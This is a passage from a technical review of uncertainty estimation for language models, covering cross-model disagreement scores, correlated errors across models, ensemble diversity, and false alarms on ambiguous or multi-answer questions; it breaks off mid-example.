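- With Mistral-7B as the reference model and a single auxiliary model, TU had a higher AUROC than AU even when the auxiliary model was less than half Mistral's size. Larger auxiliary models helped more on TriviaQA.
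- With four auxiliary models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they tested reference models of several sizes from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families, including one with 32 billion parameters. TU was always better than AU on TriviaQA, but both scores tended to become less accurate as the reference model grew.

A weaker model can therefore help check a stronger one. But the decline with size and the low result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both reasons not to assume that results from small models apply to the most capable systems.

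They also tried three reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, asking for written explanations instead of a choice of options. TU did better than AU in 10 of 15 combinations of model and task. Qwen gained the most, rising from 0.56 to 0.81 on a task about ambiguous pronouns, while Mistral fell from 0.53 to 0.43 on sorting words.

### Should a system question confident answers at all?

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, propose consulting a second model only when the reference model's answers are moderately self-consistent. They reason that very consistent answers are probably right and very inconsistent ones probably wrong, so a second model helps most in between. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this policy skips the answers that most need checking.

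Xue and colleagues first tested whether a better formula could get more information from repeated sampling. They took ten answers from the reference model and measured how strongly each one implied each of the others. They then trained a small neural network on these comparisons, using answers labeled right or wrong, to predict errors. The best existing formulas did almost as well as the network, which suggests that a better formula would gain little from self-consistency alone. Adding comparisons with a second model's answers clearly raised the network's AUROC, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

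Their detection method has two stages:

1. Measure the average dissimilarity among the reference model's ten answers, which is essentially the AU score. Accept the answer if the score is below a lower threshold, and flag it if the score is above an upper threshold.
2. For scores in between, draw ten answers from the second model. Flag the answer if the average dissimilarity between the two models exceeds a third threshold.

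Using Llama 3 70B as the second model on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. To keep 95% of this gain, the system had to call it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the test, so the "intermediate" range of self-consistency covered most questions. Calling it on 40% to 49% of questions kept 70% of the gain.

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that affect the dispute:

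| | Hamidieh and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | Five with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main tests | Five, from 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Ten, including translation, summaries and mathematics | Three sets of factual questions |
| Questions per task | 100 | 400 to choose thresholds and 400 to test them |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers per question | Ten in total | Ten from the reference model, plus ten from the second model when consulted |
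| Labels needed | None to rank answers | Labeled questions to set the thresholds |

At the checking rates that preserve 95% of the gain, Xue and colleagues' method draws about 17 to 19 answers per question on average, compared with ten for Hamidieh and colleagues' method, although the five-model version of Hamidieh's method has to load more models. These counts also don't reflect differences in model size. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter one on 72% of questions, the check adds about seven times the computation of the original ten answers.

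The temperatures matter because they affect which answers count as "highly consistent" in each study. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1.0, ten samples all give the first answer about 35% of the time. At 0.7, the probability of that answer rises to about 0.96, and all ten samples give it about 65% of the time. An error that appears in every sample in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments might therefore appear in only some samples in Xue and colleagues' and reach the second stage.

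But some errors are nearly unanimous even at the higher temperature. Xue and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Llama answered Elkie Brooks in nine of ten samples and Chris Rea, the right answer, in one. A second model, Mixtral, answered Rea in all ten. The dissimilarity was 0.183 within Llama's answers but 0.922 between the two models' answers. If the lower threshold were above 0.183, the two-stage method would accept "Elkie Brooks" without querying Mixtral.

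Errors that repeat in every sampled answer can also be common. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that when a model gave a wrong or unsupported answer, its sampled answers all had the same meaning in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and up to 99% on a set of financial summaries. A policy that trusts answers whenever the samples agree would miss these errors. Token probabilities, which don't require a second model, helped somewhat. When the samples agreed, a score based on these probabilities had a higher median for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets.

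Xue and colleagues' results support consulting a weak second model on only some questions. Performance first rose and then fell as the system consulted such a model more often. A weak model disagrees with many right answers, and these false alarms can outweigh the errors it catches.

Neither team compared the two policies on the same questions. The better choice probably depends on how often the reference model's confident answers are wrong. In the earlier calculation for gpt-4.1's confident answers on GPQA, disagreement from a model with independent errors raised the probability of error from 48% to 72%. If only 3% of confident answers were wrong, as for some of the base models Huang and colleagues tested, the same disagreement would raise that probability only to about 8%. Skipping confident answers can save money when few are wrong, but it misses a large share of the errors when many are.

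### Tests by other researchers and on newer models

A literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication of the AU, EU and TU scores, and no tests of them on reasoning models, long answers or agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps). The search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed some. *Uncovering Confident Failures* reports similar results, but it is an earlier version of Hamidieh and colleagues' paper.

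Gorbett and Jana ran the closest independent test, using seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main method, cross-model perplexity, runs the reference model's answer through a second model, which generates no answer of its own. The score is high when the second model gives the answer's tokens a low probability.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the reference model's own entropy. On GSM8K the difference was smaller (0.62 versus 0.58). When the models answered TriviaQA questions without a supporting text, the reference model's own entropy was slightly better (0.78 versus 0.75).

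Results for individual pairs of models vary widely around the averages. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy was at chance. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute the second result to the two models having similar accuracy and similar gaps in knowledge. The method can also penalize a right answer for its wording, because it scores particular tokens instead of their meaning.

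One of their simpler comparisons is closer to what a user could do. They took one answer from each model and checked whether the text matched. The results below are averages over pairs in which the second model was more accurate by at least five percentage points:

| Test | AUROC of a mismatch between two answers | AUROC of semantic entropy over ten samples from one model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.76 | 0.61 |
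| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA without a supporting text | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Because a mismatch is a yes-or-no signal, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. An AUROC of 0.76 could mean that it flags 82% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. A single answer from a more accurate model was at least about as informative as ten samples from the reference model. This supports the general idea behind TU, but a user who has access to a more accurate model might simply use its answer. Gorbett and Jana also did not restrict the comparison to confident answers, so it doesn't measure how well a mismatch detects confident errors.

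Evidence from newer models is much thinner. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with each of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and each pair gave the same most frequent answer on 48% to 63% of them. A system that warned of every disagreement would have flagged roughly 40% to 50% of the questions. These models still often disagree on hard questions, but such a high rate is little evidence of how well disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones.

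The scores may also miss errors in long answers. Hamidieh and colleagues describe their tasks as long-form generation, but many of the questions can be answered in a few words. A longer answer, such as a biography, might contain twenty claims, including a false date that the reference model repeats in every sample. If the auxiliary models give the right date and agree on everything else, the overall similarity will still be high despite the error.

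*DECK* (2026) suggests splitting a long answer into separate claims and measuring consistency and confidence for each one. The same approach could apply to comparisons between models, but a system would first have to match claims that the models order or word differently. *DECK* leaves that problem open and limits its findings to short answers.

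## When do models share the same error, and can the choice of ensemble help?

Comparing models exposes an error only if another model answers differently. A wrong answer that every model gives every time leaves the AU, TU and EU scores at zero, so it triggers no warning. Shared errors are common. On one large benchmark, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing auxiliary models that differ more from the reference model can reduce shared errors, but no known ensemble eliminates them.

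### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

The largest count of matching errors comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers published by two leaderboards, which rank models on fixed sets of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

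| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average share of matching wrong answers | Share expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A comparison would miss less than 60% of the reference model's errors, because the second model gets some of those questions right. If the second model is wrong on half of them, the comparison misses 60% of that half, or 30% of the errors.

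Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which pairs of models match most often. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with a fitted match rate of about 74% when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

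A more accurate auxiliary model can still be the better choice because it makes fewer errors. If it is wrong on 35% of the questions that the reference model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 74% of those, the comparison fails to flag 26% of the reference model's errors, slightly fewer than the 30% above.

Models from different companies may still be the same underlying model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

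These counts include all errors, whether or not the models were consistent. Ding looked at self-consistency as well when he compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Claude model | Questions that it and gpt-4.1 both missed | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

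Ding estimated the chance rates by keeping each model's wrong answers but shuffling which questions they belonged to. The difference from chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The rates are very uncertain because there were so few questions. For example, 10 matches out of 14 are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 88%.

On the shared errors, average self-consistency was at least 0.84 for gpt-4.1 and at least 0.70 for each Claude model. Many of these errors would therefore have passed both repeated sampling and comparison with another model. In Ding's main tests, gpt-4.1 got about half of the GPQA questions wrong. If it also got about 23 of these 46 wrong, comparing its answers with Sonnet's would have missed 10 of those errors, and comparing them with Opus's would have missed 6.

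### What happens with fifteen models?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested a larger and mostly newer group of 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini, the best single model, was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a vote among models this accurate would have been right about 98% of the time.

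The paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so a user who did not know which model was best would probably have gained from it. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not support the paper's inference that the group collectively "knows" the answer. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

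The paper's counts also show how a simple warning would have worked. Suppose Gemini is the reference model and the system warns whenever any of the other 14 disagrees. All 15 models missed the same five questions, so the warning would catch at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors. But all 15 were right on only 95 questions, so the system would also flag 181 of Gemini's 276 right answers. Only about one warning in eight would be correct. With this many auxiliary models, few errors are common to all of them, but the weaker models cause many false alarms.

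### Can error correlations exaggerate the overlap?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured shared errors in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with noise.

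The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"). The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes their errors in the same direction whatever they forecast. Imagine two programs that ignore the questions and pick random numbers between 0 and 1. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the two programs' errors is

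(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random number generators would therefore score almost as high as the three language models. A fairer test would compare the models with human forecasters on the same questions, using the same formula. Spiro instead cites earlier work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

His data do contain more direct evidence of a shared tendency. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

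### Why do models choose the same wrong answer?

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a common misconception there can end up in all of them. Information missing from the training data can also lead to shared errors. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, probably because the ruling came too late for their training data. Spiro suggests that similar post-training and architectures may also contribute. None of these studies varied only the training data, so we can't tell from them how much of the overlap it causes.

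Models may also favor the same answer letters. If they all avoid D, for example, their wrong answers will match more often even if they have no belief in common. Ding's chance rates allow for this. For Sonnet, letter preferences raised the expected match rate only from 33% to 38%, so they explain little of the 71% he observed.

A preference for the content of an option is harder to rule out. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, gave GPT-4o nine reading questions without their passages, asking each one 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When he removed the question as well, leaving only the options, the model still strongly favoured certain options, in some cases the same ones as before. Agreement on such an option might reflect its wording more than any knowledge of the subject.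 The open questions that people usually ask avoid this problem, so match rates from multiple-choice tests may not apply to them.

Some apparent shared errors are faults in the test. Bradley examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. The Colombian benchmark also had a faulty question, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When the key is wrong and the models are right, a disagreement check should not give a warning.

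Faulty keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Take a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong key. On those 20, both models give the true answer, so the test counts 20 matching errors. On genuine joint errors, the models match half the time:

| | Genuine joint errors | Genuine matches | Matches caused by the key | Measured match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
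| Two weak models | 200 | 100 | 20 | 120/220 = 55% |
| Two strong models | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30/40 = 75% |

The strong models appear to share more errors only because faulty questions make up a larger part of the questions they both miss. Kim and colleagues mention a related limitation, which is that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and accurate models may prefer them. Their finding that accurate models share more errors is still a good reason for caution, but the size of the effect is uncertain until someone repeats the analysis on questions with carefully checked answer keys.

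### How much of the error can disagreement reveal?

As an earlier section explained, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the avoidable loss of an ensemble's members into a visible part, which combining their predictions removes, and an invisible part, which remains. Here is the split for two models answering a yes-or-no question with a clear answer, so that all of the loss is avoidable. The ensemble averages their probabilities, and the numbers are invented:

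| Model 1, probability of the right answer | Model 2, probability of the right answer | Average loss | Visible part | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

In the last row, both models make the same confident error, so disagreement reveals none of the loss, even though it is the largest of the three.

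Calculating the visible part in this way requires knowing the right answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoid this requirement by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to one. The visible part then equals the average divergence between the combined prediction and the members' predictions, which we can calculate without knowing what comes next in the text.

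They measured both parts in families of models, each of which contains the same kind of model in several sizes. If N is the number of parameters, the visible part was roughly proportional to N^(−γ) and the invisible part to N^(−α):

| Family | γ (visible) | α (invisible) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 |
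| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Small character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 |

A larger exponent means a faster decline. The paper also gives a γ of 0.138 for Pythia in a different figure, but both values are below the family's α. The invisible part therefore shrinks faster than the visible part in every family, so the visible share grows with size.

The main weakness of this result is that it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, and for some plausible values the visible share barely grows. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared models with a larger reference model from the same or a similar family, which does not require that estimate. The visible share again increased overall. Among the larger public models, disagreement was better than a single model's entropy at identifying the passages where a model's predictions were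 furthest from the reference model's.

### Does disagreement collapse in larger models?

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite trend. Kirsch estimated epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, and found that these estimates collapse as models grow. His explanation starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

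Suppose four models answer a yes-or-no question. Two are certain of "yes" and two are certain of "no", so their mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value. If we split them into two groups, each with one "yes" model and one "no" model, and average the predictions within each group, both groups give "yes" a probability of 0.5. The mutual information between the groups is then zero, even though the four models still disagree, because it doesn't measure disagreement within a group.

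Kirsch showed the same effect with 24 image classifiers. As he combined them into fewer, larger groups, disagreement between the groups fell and became a slightly worse signal for detecting unfamiliar images. He suggests that a large neural network may average over many internal parts in a similar way. Among networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, wider ones disagreed less, although their accuracy stayed about the same. He then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, and they disagreed about as much as ten wide networks trained separately. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits his explanation but does not prove it.

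The two studies do not measure the same thing. Kirsch measures the amount of disagreement, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report both its amount and its share of the avoidable loss. The amount falls in both studies. Using the Qwen exponents and an invented starting point of 100 units of avoidable loss, 10 of them visible, the split would change as follows:

| Model size | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
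|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10.0 | 90.0 | 10% |
| 10N | 7.6 | 47.7 | 14% |
| 100N | 5.8 | 25.2 | 19% |

Disagreement falls by over 40%, yet its share of the loss nearly doubles. A warning threshold chosen for small models could therefore be too high for large ones, even if disagreement still ranks their answers well. Kirsch's wider digit classifiers, for example, disagreed less than the narrower ones but were slightly better at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images.

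The growing visible share is harder to reconcile with the finding that more accurate models share more of their errors, but the two results come from very different settings. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how well pre-trained models predict the next token in ordinary text, mostly using pairs from the same family. Kim and colleagues counted wrong answers to test questions across models from many companies. Post-training could also make a difference, since it concentrates probability on one answer. Kim and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a system that warns users about wrong answers, despite its problems with answer keys. A larger visible share of token loss does not show that disagreement catches more confident errors.

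### Which ensembles are most diverse?

The members of an ensemble can have anything from a whole training run to almost nothing in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much diversity is lost when copies of a model share part of their training. They trained small models on web text, saved them at several points, and continued from each point with the remaining data in different orders. They then compared these copies with models trained separately from the start. If the copies share the first b units of a training run of length T, the fraction of disagreement lost is approximately

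0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

At the four branching points they tested, the formula gives these values:

| Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

Most of the diversity therefore comes from the early part of training. If the formula also holds for later branching, copies that separate in the last tenth of training lose about 82% of that diversity. The largest of these models had only about 170 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial systems.

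Fine-tuned variants of one model are even more alike. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of LoRA variants from the latest branching point, the variants disagreed only a quarter to half as much as fully trained branches from the same point. Combined with the formula, this puts their disagreement at about 8% to 15% of that between separately trained models.

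Dropout requires the least work. The user randomly switches off parts of a single network each time it answers and treats the versions as an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention dropout but do not measure it. Because all the versions come from one training run, they probably share most of the model's errors. The closest evidence is an experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues, described earlier, in which adding noise to the reference model helped less than using models from other developers.

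Separately trained copies avoid the loss from shared training, but they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same data. A single larger model provides no disagreement to measure, but it predicted text better than most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested at the same total number of parameters. The gap tended to shrink with size.

Models from different developers can differ in data, architecture and post-training, and a user can compare their answers without training anything. Kim's regression suggests that choosing models from different developers helps, because matching errors were more common between models that shared a company or an architecture, but the benefit on Helm was small. When models in the Colombian benchmark were grouped by how often they chose the same option, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result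 is weak evidence about shared errors, because two models with accuracies of 87% and 90% must agree on at least 77% of the questions.

| Ensemble | What the members share | Evidence on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout or added noise | The whole training run | Smaller gains from noise than from other developers' models; dropout not measured |
| LoRA variants | All the original parameters | About 8% to 15% of the disagreement between separate copies |
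| Late branches | The early part of training | About 30% of that disagreement after sharing 62.5% of training |
| Separately trained copies | Architecture and data | The standard of comparison for the rows above |
| Models from different developers | Much public data and similar methods | Fewer matching errors than within a company, but still far above chance |

For most users, the evidence favours combining models from different developers. But the visible part of the loss measures how much an ensemble improves on its average member. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that an ensemble of unequal models can improve on the average without improving on its best member. This happened in the Colombian vote.

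### Can developers predict or reduce shared failure?

Training models to disagree does not seem to be enough. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training penalty that favored differences between the ensemble's members. Disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the gain from combining them. Much of the new disagreement came from errors that the penalty had caused.

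Another approach is to select models that already differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in ordinary writing predict which models fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how similar the responses were with a file compressor. A compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance is

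[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if the texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. Two texts can seem close just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou estimated this effect by scrambling each response and measuring the distance again, then removed it from the original distance.

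They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair, they calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for each model's error rate and for how often other models chose those wrong answers. On the corrected scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum. The average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the open-ended responses made almost no difference, with corresponding averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

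This is a promising way to look for auxiliary models because it needs only text, not an answer key. But the relationship between distance and shared failure is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The correlation was negative on each of the ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. It also depends on correcting for character frequencies. Without that correction, more distant pairs shared slightly more failures. Tieman and Markou did not build ensembles from the most distant models, so it is unknown whether such ensembles would catch more errors.

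An auxiliary model can be something other than a language model. *LLM Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* compares Qwen-2.5 7B with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees from tables of data, on a prediction task using patients' clinical records. XGBoost learns from the records themselves instead of internet text, so it should be less likely to share errors that a language model learned from that text.

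The comparison covers the two predictions and an estimate of how much each model relied on each item in the patient's record, such as a test result. A calibrator uses the differences to estimate how reliable the language model is for that patient. This lowered the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080. Qwen's stated confidence was of little use because it stayed between 0.86 and 0.94 whether its accuracy was 49% or 75%.

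The lower ECE does not show that the calibrator can identify individual errors. An AUROC for its estimates would be more informative. The classifier, XGBoost, may also give the better answer. On cases where XGBoost was right 99% of the time, Qwen was right on only 64.8%, so a user would be better off with XGBoost's prediction than with a warning about Qwen's. Comparing the two is more useful where XGBoost was moderately uncertain, because they were about equally accurate there (73.1% for XGBoost and 73.8% for Qwen).

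## When does disagreement arise although the answer is right?

Auxiliary models can disagree with the reference model even when its answer is right, which causes a false alarm. This can happen when the question has several right answers, when it is ambiguous, or when the auxiliary models are weaker than the reference model.

In these invented examples, every model gives the same answer in every sample, and similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for different ones:

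| Question | Reference model | Four auxiliary models | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an animal that lives in the desert | Camel | Camel, scorpion, fennec fox, rattlesnake | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| When did *The Office* end? | 2013 | 2013, 2013, 2003, 2003 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A mathematics problem whose answer is 48 | 48 | 48, 46, 52, 96 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A confident error could also produce any of these scores. The desert question needs no warning, because all four animals are correct answers. The American version of *The Office* ended in 2013 and the British one in 2003, so the answer depends on which series the user means. On the mathematics problem, three auxiliary models are wrong, yet the scores are the same as for the desert question.

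Models can also appear to disagree when they word correct answers differently. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that TU improved little on GSM8K partly because the task allows several valid or differently styled answers. Each GSM8K problem has a single numerical answer, but the models also wrote out their reasoning, so two correct solutions that took different steps may have looked less similar than they should have.

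### Weaker auxiliary models

With Llama as the reference model on GSM8K, the AUROC of EU was only 0.346, so a right answer had a higher EU than a wrong one in about 65% of pairs. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on this task, so the others must often have given different answers when Llama was right.

Weak auxiliary models are only part of the explanation, because EU is TU minus AU. Suppose Llama always gives the right answer to one problem and half of the auxiliary answers contradict it. AU is then 0, and TU and EU are both 0.5. On a second problem, Llama gives a different wrong answer in every sample, and none of them matches an auxiliary answer. AU and TU are both 1, so EU is 0. TU correctly ranks the second problem as riskier, but EU reverses the order.

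The XSum summaries show a similar pattern. The judge accepted 48% of Qwen's summaries but at most 20% of any other model's, and Qwen's EU had an AUROC of 0.31. Llama's was also low, at 0.37. However, Llama was no more accurate than Mistral (19% against 20%), and Mistral's EU reached 0.65. Self-consistency predicted errors well for Qwen and Llama but not for Mistral, so subtracting AU probably matters here too.

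The comparison can still be useful when the reference model is stronger. On TriviaQA, as described earlier, smaller auxiliary models helped to check a much larger one.

### When models succeed on the same questions

Hamidieh and colleagues used two measures to study which tasks suit the EU score. Redundancy, J, measures how much the models' correct answers overlap. For two models, it is the number of questions both get right divided by the number at least one gets right. For more than two, J is the average over all pairs. Complementarity, G, is the share of questions that at least one model gets right, minus the accuracy of the best single model.

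Suppose two models each get six out of ten questions right. If they share five of those, at least one is right on seven questions, so J is 5/7, or 0.71, and G is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If they share only three, at least one is right on nine, so J is 3/9, or 0.33, and G is 0.3. In the second case, each model contradicts half of the other's right answers.

Across tasks, the AUROC of EU correlated at 0.72 with redundancy and −0.72 with complementarity, so EU worked best where the models succeeded on the same questions. On such tasks, right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ, so a high EU usually indicates an error. Where models succeed on different questions, a right answer often differs from the auxiliary models' wrong ones, which raises its EU.

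This makes it harder to choose models for a diverse ensemble. Ideally, the auxiliary model would be right whenever the reference model is right and make different mistakes on the other questions. A model with different strengths catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, because it gets some questions wrong that the reference model gets right.

The correlations are based on very few tasks. Hamidieh and colleagues tested ten, but the p-value they report for the correlation of 0.72 with redundancy, 0.03, is consistent with nine. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

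Redundancy is also hard to separate from accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must have a redundancy of at least 0.9. In the published results, a task's average accuracy correlates with the AUROC of EU at about 0.82, so EU may simply work better on easy tasks. Without conversational questions and translation, where errors were rare, the correlation falls to about 0.44. The paper also gives conflicting figures for EU on translation, and using the lower one (0.38 instead of 0.70) would reduce the correlation over all ten tasks to about 0.2.

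### Several answers and several readings

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of question affect a single model's uncertainty scores. They created 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 to draft the wording and people to check it. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has more than one, and any of them is accepted, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, for example by asking about a language spoken in "that region" without naming the region.

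The researchers tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They judged each measure by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which reflects how much accuracy improves as a system discards the most uncertain answers. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is perfect. An answer to a question with missing information counted as wrong unless the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table shows averages over the five models:

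| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Consistency between samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Right answers received higher uncertainty scores when the question had several right answers. If a model splits its probability equally among N right answers, each has a probability of 1/N and a score of −ln(1/N) = ln N. For a question that asks for a desert animal and has ten right answers, each answer's score is 2.3. Repeated sampling also produces different animals, which lowers self-consistency.

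The effect varied between models. Semantic entropy's PRR fell by 0.12 for Gemma, barely changed for Qwen and rose slightly for the smaller Llama. The averages therefore imply a fall of about 0.35 for the two most accurate models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. That could mean the problem is worse for stronger models, but GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the questions with one answer and 44 on those with several, so its figures are uncertain.

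When a question was ambiguous, the models usually chose one reading and answered confidently. They asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, though the prompt discouraged this by telling them to give only the answer in one short sentence. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions they answered wrongly. Goloburda and colleagues conclude that ambiguity lowers the scores. Their comparison shows that unanswerable questions can get lower uncertainty scores than ordinary errors, but it doesn't show that removing information from a question lowers its score.

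Comparing several models might reveal ambiguity that a single model's answers don't show, provided the models interpret the question differently, as in the example of *The Office*. If they all answer about the American series, TU is 0 and the user gets no sign that the question was unclear.

### Why do the usual estimators fail under ambiguity?

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the usual estimators work only because researchers test them on questions with one right answer. They concentrate on questions whose several answers no clarification would reduce to one, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Let p\* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's distribution. They define the uncertainties as

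total = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, Σ p\*(y) ln[p\*(y)/p(y)] summed over the answers y, is the epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one.

If a question has one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability over several answers therefore has high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69.

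A consistent model is harder to judge, because it can be consistently wrong. Tomov and colleagues use the model's average loss to bound how often this can happen. The loss on a question is −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer, and the average is taken over all questions. Suppose a model is confident on 80% of questions and gives its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.95 on each of them. If its average loss is 0.5, at least 79% of these confident answers are guaranteed to be right. If the loss is 2, the guarantee falls to about 17%. Self-consistency is therefore informative for models that rarely make confident errors, but a model with a high loss may make many of them.

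With several right answers, the link between variation and epistemic uncertainty can reverse. One of the paper's questions asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and its estimated true distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. Here are two hypothetical models:

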